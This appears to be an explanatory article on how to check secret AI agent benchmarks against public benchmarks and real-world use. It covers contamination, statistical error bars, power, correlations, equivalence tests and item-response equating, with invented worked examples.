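# Checking hidden agent benchmarks against public benchmarks and real-world performance

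## Hidden agent benchmarks and why they need an outside check

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system must carry out over many steps with tools, and a rule for scoring the result. A task might be to fix a bug, translate software into another programming language, or change a customer's flight in an airline's booking system. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments use the scores to estimate how far one country's models trail another's. Many of the best-known benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the tasks and run a model on them. A hidden suite is an agent benchmark whose owner keeps the tasks from the public and, as far as possible, from the companies that build the models. The suite's custodian is the organisation that holds it and runs models on it.

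Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret makes it harder for models to memorize them, but it also means outsiders can't see what a score is based on. To judge what it means that a model solved 44% of a custodian's tasks, they have to compare the result with things they can see, such as scores on public benchmarks or the model's effect on people who use it at work. What those comparisons can establish depends a good deal on how a score is produced.

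### One task, from prompt to score

Suppose a town library lends books using an open-source program, and a member complains that she was fined for a book she returned on the day it was due. To turn this into a benchmark task, the task writer saves a copy of the program from before the bug was fixed. The model gets only that copy and the text of the complaint.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. It supplies instructions and tools (here, commands to read a file, edit a file and run a program), passes the result of each command back to the model, and enforces limits, such as 100 turns or a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In the library task, the model lists the files, opens the one that computes fines, and finds a comparison that means "on or after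 the due date" when it should mean "after the due date". It changes the line, tries an example, and reports that it has finished.

A grader then turns the result into a mark. It can be a program, a second AI model with a marking scheme, or a person. For code it is usually a program, and it doesn't use the model's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. The library grader runs 42 tests that the model has never seen. Two of them fail on the original program and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other 40 check that the repair didn't break something else, so they pass on the original and should still pass afterwards. An attempt scores 1 if all 42 tests pass and 0 otherwise. Models do not act the same way on every run, so a careful custodian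 repeats each task several times and averages the scores. A headline score such as "62%" is an average over attempts and then over tasks.

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025) examined it for the research group Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* and found that the harness can change a score substantially. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks in one harness and 33.2% in another. With their own tooling, they measured 33% for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had reported 57.6% with a different harness. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, so two scores for the same model may describe rather different systems.

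The grader can also be wrong. Suppose the programmer who originally fixed the library's bug also added a function named `days_late`, and the hidden tests call that function, but the complaint never mentions it. Any model that repairs the bug without adding a function of that name will fail, however good the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a real task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions.

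### Why custodians hide their tasks

The main reason for keeping a benchmark hidden is contamination, which occurs when its tasks or solutions end up in a model's training data. OpenAI compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task over 15 turns. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to reproduce the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create.

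Contamination can happen without bad faith, because the tasks come from public code and developers train on public code. Deliberate training on the test is a separate concern. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination more broadly, as any exposure to evaluation material before testing, and lists fine-tuning sets (the examples for a model's later, targeted training) and repeated development cycles among its routes. A developer can train directly on published tasks, or can repeatedly adjust a model and keep whichever version scores best, which leaks information about the test into the model more slowly.

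No one can reliably check for contamination afterwards, either. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), no single detection method covers every type of contamination, and a benchmark that is clean today may appear in a later web crawl. Hiding the tasks seems like the obvious remedy. ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* gives the standard justification, which is that scores on a hidden test set should reflect generalisation rather than overfitting to public tasks.

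*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a private test set closes only one route to inflated scores. An agent may still come across answers during the test, for instance on the web. Even a score free of contamination can be impossible to interpret if nobody reports the harness or how much effort went into getting the best performance from the model.

### Who the custodians are

Governments, independent evaluators, data companies and prize foundations all hold hidden benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tests models on PortBench, its own non-public software benchmark. The independent evaluator METR (2026) keeps about 85% of a suite of roughly 230 tasks private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a coding benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has one public part and two private parts. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs competitions on abstract puzzles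 called ARC-AGI. The latest version is interactive, so a model has to act step by step.

Some hidden benchmarks are more private than others. To test a commercial model, a custodian normally has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires developers to agree not to retain any data, but it calls the set "semi-private" because some leakage is still possible over time. A more private set goes only to a few trusted parties. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports four levels of privacy in HCAST, the largest component of METR's task suite. Some tasks have been seen only by METR, others have the problem online but not the solution, and some have both online.

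### What readers lose

The flaws people have found by reading the tasks in public benchmarks are the best guide to what might be wrong with a hidden one.

After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then audited its 731 public tasks. AI agents flagged suspicious tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some faults lower scores by causing good work to fail, as when tests require one particular implementation or prompts leave out a requirement. Tests that barely check the requested feature raise scores, because incomplete work passes. A reader who knew only that 30% of a hidden suite was broken could not tell whether its scores were too high or too low.

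An unrepresentative choice of tasks is just as hard to see from outside. Brand and Denain counted the SWE-bench Verified tasks by source and found that nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django. This skew can't be seen in an average score, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict performance on other software.

When tasks are public, a second team can also correct the first team's estimate of how many are flawed. In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed. Eight months later OpenAI reported on 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, without counting any faults in the other 362. Both teams were competent and careful, yet their estimates differed widely. For a hidden suite, the custodian's estimate is usually the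 only one, if there is one at all. Outside oversight is only a partial remedy. The ARC Prize Foundation has an independent academic panel, but under the foundation's policy the panel reviews methods and not every result.

### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Nobody can observe a child's reading ability directly, so the evidence that a reading test works has to come from how its scores relate to other things.

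Convergent validity is agreement between two measures that are meant to capture the same ability. For example, a girl does well on a written reading test, and a teacher who has listened to her read aloud and answer questions also rates her a strong reader. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted that the two methods be independent. If the girl gets the same mark on two near-identical written papers a week apart, that shows the test is reliable, meaning that it gives steady results, but not that it measures reading. Campbell and Fiske treated the difference between reliability and validity as a matter of degree, with agreement between very similar methods at one end and very different methods at the other. The public and hidden parts of one coding benchmark sit close to the reliability end because they share authors,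 a harness and a style of grading, so agreement between them is good evidence against contamination but rather weak evidence that either part measures software engineering.

A test has discriminant validity when its scores don't track those of tests meant to measure something else. A reading test, for example, should not track athletic ability. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated no better with one another than with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so it had not been shown to measure anything separate. A hidden coding suite that ranked models exactly as a chemistry quiz does would raise the same doubt, though strong models tend to be strong at many things, so discriminant evidence is hard to get.

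Criterion validity is agreement between a test score and the real outcome the test is meant to stand for. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who tests whether workers can manipulate blocks because the score may predict something he cares about, even though he doesn't care about that skill itself. For a coding agent, the outcome that matters might be whether a project's maintainers accept its patches.

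Cronbach and Meehl also warned against assuming that the criterion a test is checked against is correct. Early intelligence tests won acceptance because their scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Once the tests were established, if a pupil scored high but the teacher had a low opinion of them, psychologists looked for what had distorted the teacher's view. When two measures of the same supposed ability disagree, the correlation alone cannot show which one is at fault, or whether the ability was a coherent concept in the first place. A gap between a hidden suite and a public benchmark therefore does not necessarily mean that the hidden suite is flawed.

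### Four things that can agree or disagree

Two benchmarks can agree in at least four ways: on score levels, on the ranking of models, on the trend over time, or on the lag (the number of months by which one developer trails another). Three invented models from two invented developers, North and South, show how benchmarks can agree in some of these ways but not others.

| Model | Developer | Release | Public suite | Hidden suite |
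|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | North | January | 60% | 20% |
| Birch | South | July | 70% | 22% |
| Cedar | North | July | 80% | 40% |

The rankings match perfectly: Cedar, Birch, Alder on both suites. Rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that says how far two suites put the same models in the same order, is 1. (Three models can stand in only six orders, so luck alone would produce this match one time in six.)

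Scores on the public and hidden tasks differ by 40 to 48 points. This doesn't necessarily mean contamination, because the hidden tasks may be harder. The ARC Prize Foundation expects public scores to be higher than semi-private scores on the first version of ARC-AGI, where the public tasks are easier, and lower on the third, where they are harder.

The trends agree. In six months North gained 20 points on each suite.

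Birch ranks the same on both suites, but South's estimated lag behind North is almost twice as long on the hidden suite. On the public suite, Birch scores halfway between North's two models, so if North improved steadily, South in July is where North was at the start of April, three months behind. On the hidden suite, Birch scores only slightly above Alder, North's older model, and the same calculation gives a lag of nearly five and a half months.

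Which kind of agreement matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two models needs the ranking, while a regulator with a fixed danger threshold needs the level. Arguments about competition between countries usually depend on the lag, and estimates of it can differ widely. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released some two months earlier, but CAISI, whose evaluation included non-public benchmarks, estimated the lag at about eight months.

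## How much agreement or disagreement a small suite can detect

When a hidden suite and a public benchmark disagree, a reader first has to know whether chance alone could have produced the gap. It often could, because expert-written tasks are expensive and hidden suites tend to be small. For example, a hidden suite might have 40 tasks and a public benchmark 500, the size of SWE-bench Verified.

### The error in one score

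Suppose a model solves 20 of the 40 hidden tasks, a score of 50%. On another 40 tasks of the same kind it would probably score a little higher or lower. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the score and what the model would average over an endless supply of similar tasks. When each task counts as simply solved or unsolved,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 34.5% to 65.5%. On the 500 public tasks the standard error of the same score is 2.2 points.

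*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied these formulas to language models when developers mostly printed the best score in bold and gave no margin of error. It treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger unseen population of tasks. Outsiders cannot check whether a hidden suite was drawn this way.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is guidance from NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact tasks in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the tasks that might have been in it. The two need different error bars, and according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Comparing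 a hidden suite with a public one requires generalized accuracy, because the two suites have no tasks in common.

The distinction also determines how much a custodian gains by running each task several times. Repeated runs reduce the error from a model's inconsistency, but not the error from which tasks happened to be chosen for the suite. In an example of Miller's, the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, so a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the choice of tasks and two thirds from inconsistency. With 40 such tasks, running each four times instead of once would cut the standard error from 7.9 points to 5.6, and further runs could not bring it below 4.6.

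NIST's guidance recommends that evaluators consider a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each model's ability while allowing every question its own difficulty. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks and got similar scores to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which the method offers some ways to check. All three benchmarks use questions and answers, so it's less clear how well the assumptions hold for agents. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple binomial sampling predicts, especially with agents. A formula that treats every attempt as an independent coin toss can therefore understate the error.

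The 1.96 rule itself is also less reliable with only 40 results, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell curve only for averages of many independent results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. The usual "95%" intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

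The rule fails most obviously at the extremes. If a model solves none of the 40 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model were certain to fail every similar task. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

If an agent solves 0 of 40 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 8.8%. If it solves 38, the interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6%, whereas the usual normal-approximation interval extends to an impossible 102%. At 20 out of 40 the two methods agree to within a percentage point, so the choice between them matters mainly for suites that are very hard or nearly solved.

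### Telling two models apart

Suppose two models each score around 50% on the hidden suite. If only their average scores are available, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is √(7.9² + 7.9²) = 11.2 points. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × 11.2, or about 22 points.

If the true gap is 22 points, the test will miss it about half the time, because luck will push the observed gap below 22 about as often as above it. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Reaching 80% power requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which here is 31 points. One model would have to solve about 34% of such tasks and the other about 65%.

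Comparing the models task by task usually helps. Tasks that both models solve, or that both fail, do not help to decide which is better. Let b be the share of tasks that only model A solves and c the share that only model B solves. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

SE(paired) = √( ( b + c − (b − c)² ) / n ).

If the models succeed and fail independently of each other, b + c is about a half and pairing does not reduce the standard error. But models tend to fail the same tasks. If two equally good models disagree on only 10 of the 40 tasks, the standard error of the gap falls from 11.2 points to 7.9, and the gap detectable with 80% power falls from 31 points to 22. This case seems typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about equal to the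 standard error of one model's score.

Even if every disagreement between two agents favors the same one, the gap must reach a minimum size to be statistically significant. Suppose agent A solves m tasks that agent B fails, and B solves none that A fails. An exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 0.063 for five tasks and 0.031 for six. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) concludes that on a suite of n tasks, no observed gap smaller than 6/n can be significant at the 5% level. For 40 tasks, the minimum is 15 points. On a 48-task version of SWE-bench it is 12.5 points, but given how often real agents disagree in both directions, the true gap must be 20.7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study used 33 tasks from AssistantBench, a benchmark of web tasks, for which the minimum is 18.2 points. The best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so the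 test could not separate any two of them.

Repeated runs help a paired comparison more than a single score, because the choice of tasks affects similar models in similar ways and its effect largely cancels out. Wang found that run-to-run noise is typically the larger part of what remains. If it is twice the size of the noise from the choice of tasks, running each of the 40 tasks five times would cut the paired error from 7.9 points to 4.7, and the detectable gap from 22 points to 13. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) puts the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point improvement at about nine per agent. That calculation covers only the noise between runs on a fixed set of tasks, so it does not show that the improvement in benchmark accuracy would carry over to new tasks.

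For small differences there is little substitute for more tasks. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes 969 questions, even with no run-to-run noise. (There is a slip in his arithmetic, and the correlation he assumes actually gives 727.)

Outsiders usually can't do the paired calculation for a hidden suite because the custodian publishes only averages. For a single run each of models A and B, the custodian could fix this without revealing anything about the tasks by reporting just how many tasks A alone solved and how many B alone solved.

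### Tasks that come in groups

The calculations so far treat the 40 tasks as independent. In practice, several tasks often come from the same software repository or are variations on one idea. A model that does badly on one of them will probably do badly on the others, so each additional task from the group adds less information than an independent task would.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost. If tasks come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

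design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ on real results. It was only about 0.03 to 0.04 for a typical system between tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, but about 0.74 between versions of the same school mathematics problem in the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. If a hidden suite has ten families of four tasks, a ρ of 0.037 means its 40 tasks give as much information as 36 independent ones. At a ρ of 0.74 they give only as much as about 12, and the standard error of a 50% score is 14.2 points, compared with 7.9 if all 40 tasks were independent.

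Even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and measured how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 7.1 points when the tasks were drawn at random from the whole benchmark. It rose to 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two repositories, making those 40 tasks about as precise as 26 random ones. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly more precise than a random draw. Much of the repository effect came from differences in difficulty, since some projects have harder bugs.

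The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the ordinary formula. Miller found that it tripled the error on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage. But that benchmark had 588 passages, and the correction is unreliable with only a few groups. Qiu tried a related correction that resamples whole repositories. With two repositories, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. When ρ was estimated from earlier systems' results and the ordinary interval was widened to match, the intervals contained the true score 94% or 95% of the time. Ten earlier systems were enough to estimate ρ, and three worked nearly as well. A custodian that has already tested a handful of models therefore probably has enough data to make this correction.

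### Whether one model loses more than another

Harder hidden tasks should lower every model's score, so a more informative test than the size of one model's drop is whether one model drops further than another. Write P for a public score and H for a hidden one. The excess drop of model A over model B is

D = (P_A − H_A) − (P_B − H_B) = (P_A − P_B) − (H_A − H_B).

The rearranged version on the right is easier to work with. It is the gap between the models on the public benchmark minus their gap on the hidden suite. The suites contain different tasks, so the errors in the two gaps are independent and their variances add. With all the scores near 50% and no pairing,

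SE(D) = √( 2 × 0.25/500 + 2 × 0.25/40 ) = 11.6 points.

Almost all of this standard error comes from the hidden suite, and it would still be 11.2 points with an infinitely large public benchmark. A's score has to drop 33 points more than B's for the difference to be detected with 80% power. If the custodian pairs results by task within each suite, and the errors follow Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error falls to 8.2 points and the detectable difference falls to 23 points.

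The table shows how slowly these thresholds fall as a hidden suite grows. All figures are in percentage points and assume scores near 50%, one run per task, independent tasks and a 500-task public benchmark. The last four columns give the true difference needed for 80% power.

| Hidden tasks | SE of one score | Gap, unpaired | Gap, paired | Excess drop, unpaired | Excess drop, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
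| 40 | 7.9 | 31 | 22 | 33 | 23 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 20 | 14 | 22 | 15 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 14 | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

The invented model Birch scored 48 points lower on the hidden suite than on the public one, and Cedar, also invented, scored 40 points lower. Birch's extra 8-point drop would be weak evidence of contamination if the public suite had 500 tasks and the hidden suite 50, because the unpaired standard error of those 8 points would be 9.5. The estimate that Birch's developer, South, trailed North by nearly five and a half months on the hidden suite is also very uncertain, because it came from an 18-point gap with a standard error of 9 points. Even if we knew North's rate of progress exactly, the 95% interval for the lag would run from about zero to nearly eleven months.

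A significant excess drop can also appear when no model has had an unfair advantage, because harder tasks do not lower every model's score by the same number of points. Statisticians often work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success rate p, where a given increase in difficulty shifts every model by the same amount. A shift that lowers a strong model from 90% to 70%, a loss of 20 points, lowers a weaker one from 50% to 21%, a loss of 29 points. The safest approaches are to compare models with similar public scores or to measure the drops in log-odds. Item response theory extends the second approach by estimating a difficulty for every task.

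Checking many pairs also increases the chance of false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if none of them truly differ, a test at the 5% level will still flag about two. The most suspicious-looking pair therefore needs a stricter threshold than a pair chosen in advance.

### Correlations across several models

When several models have been run on both suites, a correlation is the obvious way to summarize how well the results agree. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlations compare only the order in which each suite places the models.

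Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. Without ties it equals

1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is now the number of models. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of models. If C pairs are in the same order on both suites and D pairs are in opposite orders, it is

(C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 ).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the public benchmark and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 on the hidden suite. Four models have moved one place each, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs have swapped, so Kendall's coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two random orderings of five models have a Kendall's coefficient of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time.

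Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied how researchers used correlation coefficients to validate new benchmarks. They covered more than 40 benchmarks, mostly sets of questions for chat models, with results up to January 2024. Pearson's correlation was about 0.2 higher than Kendall's on the same data, yet some researchers counted anything above 0.8 as agreement whichever coefficient they used. Kendall's coefficient between two popular chatbot benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models included. The paper recommends using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of quality, and comparing a new benchmark with an average of several established ones.

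A correlation measured across only ten models is very uncertain. The standard interval for a Pearson correlation r uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln( (1 + r)/(1 − r) ), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.8 and ten models, z is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.38. Converted back to correlations, the 95% interval is 0.34 to 0.95, which ranges from weak to nearly perfect agreement. With 20 models and the same r, it is 0.55 to 0.92. These intervals assume that the models are independent draws, an assumption that fails when the sample includes several versions of one developer's model.

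Real agent benchmarks produce ranges just as wide. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compared average scores on nine agent benchmarks with scores on four outside ones. For one outside benchmark, with only six models, Kendall's coefficient was 0.33, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.85. For SWE-bench Verified, with 20 models, it was 0.57, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.75.

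#### Noise makes agreement look weaker

Random error in either suite pulls a correlation towards zero. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models. If two suites have reliabilities R₁ and R₂ and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, two suites that measure exactly the same ability will have a correlation of √0.63, or 0.79, rather than 1. Psychologists call this reduction attenuation. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.79 corrects for it, but with few models the corrected figure is very uncertain and can exceed 1.

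Whether 0.7 and 0.9 are realistic depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models across harnesses. Because some models do better in one harness and others in another, even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.10. So if a custodian uses its own harness and the public scores come from another, a weak correlation may have little to do with the tasks. If both suites use the same harness, a model that suits it does well on both, and the correlation overstates how much the suites agree about the models themselves.

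#### A wide range of models makes agreement look stronger

Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. The error in a 40-task score is about 8 points for any model, but the real differences between models may be large or small. The next table shows roughly what correlation to expect between a 40-task suite and a 500-task suite that measure exactly the same ability, as the spread of the models' true scores changes.

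| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 25 points (several generations of models) | 0.95 |
| 12 points | 0.82 |
| 5 points (close competitors) | 0.49 |

The same two suites could therefore appear to agree almost perfectly in one study and only loosely in another. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks correlated less when compared on models next to each other in the rankings than on the same number of models picked at random, and that they almost never agreed on the top three.

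Mixing old and new models can create a strong correlation between two suites even when their rankings of the new models are unrelated. Suppose five old models score around 20% on both suites and five new ones around 70%. Within each group, scores vary by about 5 points, and a model's score on one suite is unrelated to its score on the other. The correlation across all ten models is about 0.96 because both suites separate old models from new ones, but that doesn't help a company choose among the five new ones. The correlation among models released within a few months of each other is a better test of whether a hidden suite ranks current models as a public benchmark does, although using fewer models widens the interval.

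### When a test finds no difference

With a small suite, finding "no significant difference" between hidden and public results is very weak evidence that the two agree. Suppose contamination has given A an advantage, so that its score drops 15 points more than B's from the public tasks to the hidden ones. With 40 hidden tasks, 500 public ones and no pairing, the test will miss this difference three times out of four. With pairing, it would still miss it more than half the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) works out a similar case, in which a change to an agent truly fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none. A paired test on 60 tasks would detect that improvement about 8% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks.

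Showing that two results agree requires an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that they differ by a meaningful amount and checks whether the data rule this out. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. (The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.) If the interval extends outside the margin, the data haven't established agreement, even if the observed difference is zero.

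Showing equivalence takes far more data than most hidden suites can supply. An equivalence test has an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero only if the margin is at least 2.93 standard errors. For the excess drop with 40 hidden and 500 public tasks, that is 24 points even with pairing, and few people would call a difference that large too small to matter. A 10-point margin would take about 370 hidden tasks. With one run per task, no number of hidden tasks is enough for a 5-point margin, because the 500 public tasks alone contribute too much error.

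Even carefully planned tests have these limits. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes an experiment with the equivalent of 400 to 550 independent pairs of results. The smallest effect it could detect is 8 to 10 points, corrected from 4 to 5 in an earlier draft. Showing equivalence within 5 points would take about 1,500 pairs, so the experiment can find the direction of an effect but can't establish that there is none. A 40-task hidden suite can still rule out a very large excess drop. If two models lose the same number of points, the paired 90% interval for the difference between their drops is plus or minus 13.5 points, so a true difference of 20 points is unlikely but one of 10 points is quite possible.

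## Putting hidden and public tasks on one scale

Hidden tasks may be harder than public ones, so an evaluator needs to know how hard each task is on a scale that covers both sets. Exam boards face the same problem whenever they replace last year's questions with new ones, and they call their solution equating.

### How exam boards compare different exams

Suppose a board sets one form of a nursing exam in March and another in June. The March candidates average 70% and the June candidates 64%. The averages alone don't show whether the June questions were harder or the June candidates less able, so the board includes the same 20 questions, known as anchor items, in both forms. If the two groups do equally well on the anchors, they are probably about equally able, and the six-point gap comes from harder questions elsewhere in the June form. If the June group also does worse on the anchors, lower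 ability explains at least some of the gap.

The method works only if the anchors are equally hard for both groups. If a coaching school gets hold of them in April, the June candidates will look more able than they are, and the board will wrongly conclude that the rest of the June form was very hard.

### Estimating ability and difficulty

Equating often relies on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of successes and failures. For AI, the test-takers are models and the questions are tasks. The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model:

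success probability = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. The difference θ − δ is the log-odds of success. To fit the model, an analyst searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable.

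*CWE-bench* (2026) applies item response theory (IRT) to 250 computer-security tasks, each attempted four times by every agent. Because all the agents attempted the same tasks, their estimated abilities rank them in the same order as their plain scores. IRT also places agents and tasks on a common scale. Sixty-six tasks have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent has an estimated chance of less than 50% on each of them.

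A high δ doesn't necessarily mean that a task is hard. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that estimated difficulty can also reflect the strictness of the grader, the agents' familiarity with the task, and noise. Estimated ability can reflect the quality of the harness. If a hidden suite's tasks get very high difficulty estimates, the tasks may be hard or their tests may reject good work, and an outsider can't tell which from the fit alone.

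The two-parameter model gives each task a second number, its discrimination a:

success probability = σ( a(θ − δ) ).

Discrimination (a) is how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 2, a model one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that plain accuracy treats all tasks equally. The two-parameter model instead gives more credit for solving tasks with high discrimination, so two models that solve the same number of tasks can get different ability estimates.

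Some analysts add more parameters. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) gives each software task four, including a ceiling on the success rate. A ceiling makes sense for tasks with faulty tests, which even a perfect agent would sometimes fail. But analysts have to estimate every extra parameter from the same table of results, which is usually small for a hidden suite.

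### Linking two suites through shared tasks

The one-parameter formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − δ, so adding 0.6 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its predictions. The zero point of each fit is therefore arbitrary. If an analyst fits a hidden suite and a public benchmark separately, an ability of 1.0 on one scale may correspond to 1.6 on the other.

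An anchor task is a task that appears in both suites and ties their scales together. The simplest way to use anchors is to calibrate each suite separately, subtract each anchor's hidden difficulty from its public difficulty, and average the results. The average is the link. Adding it to every ability and difficulty on the hidden scale converts them to the public one. (In the two-parameter model the unit of the scale is arbitrary as well, so the analyst also has to estimate a stretch.)

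Suppose five anchors come out like this:

| Anchor | Hidden scale | Public scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The average shift is 0.34, but none of the anchors shifted by that amount. Four shifted by exactly 0.6, as they would if the two scales differed only in their zero points. The fifth should then have had a public difficulty of 1.5, but it had 0.2. That difference of 1.3 would raise a 50% chance of success to 79%. The fifth task's solution may have leaked to the models tested on the public benchmark, or the public run may have used a more generous harness or grader.

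Without the fifth anchor, the link is 0.6, so a model with an ability of 1.0 on the hidden scale has an ability of 1.6 on the public scale, instead of the 1.34 calculated with the first link. The bad anchor had made every model tested on the hidden suite look weaker than it was.

Estimates from real anchors are always noisier than this. If each suite were run once on ten different models, the fifth anchor's departure from the other four would have a standard error of at least 1.0, so a departure of 1.3 could easily be chance. With 40 models on each suite, the standard error could fall to 0.5, and a departure of 1.3 would then be unlikely to arise by chance.

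The alternative is joint calibration. The analyst puts all the results in one table, leaves blanks where a model didn't attempt a task, and estimates all the task difficulties and model abilities together. Each anchor gets a single difficulty, so there is no shift to calculate. Joint calibration uses the data more fully, but it can hide a bad anchor because the analyst no longer has two difficulties to compare. The analyst has to check instead whether some models do much better on an anchor than their abilities predict.

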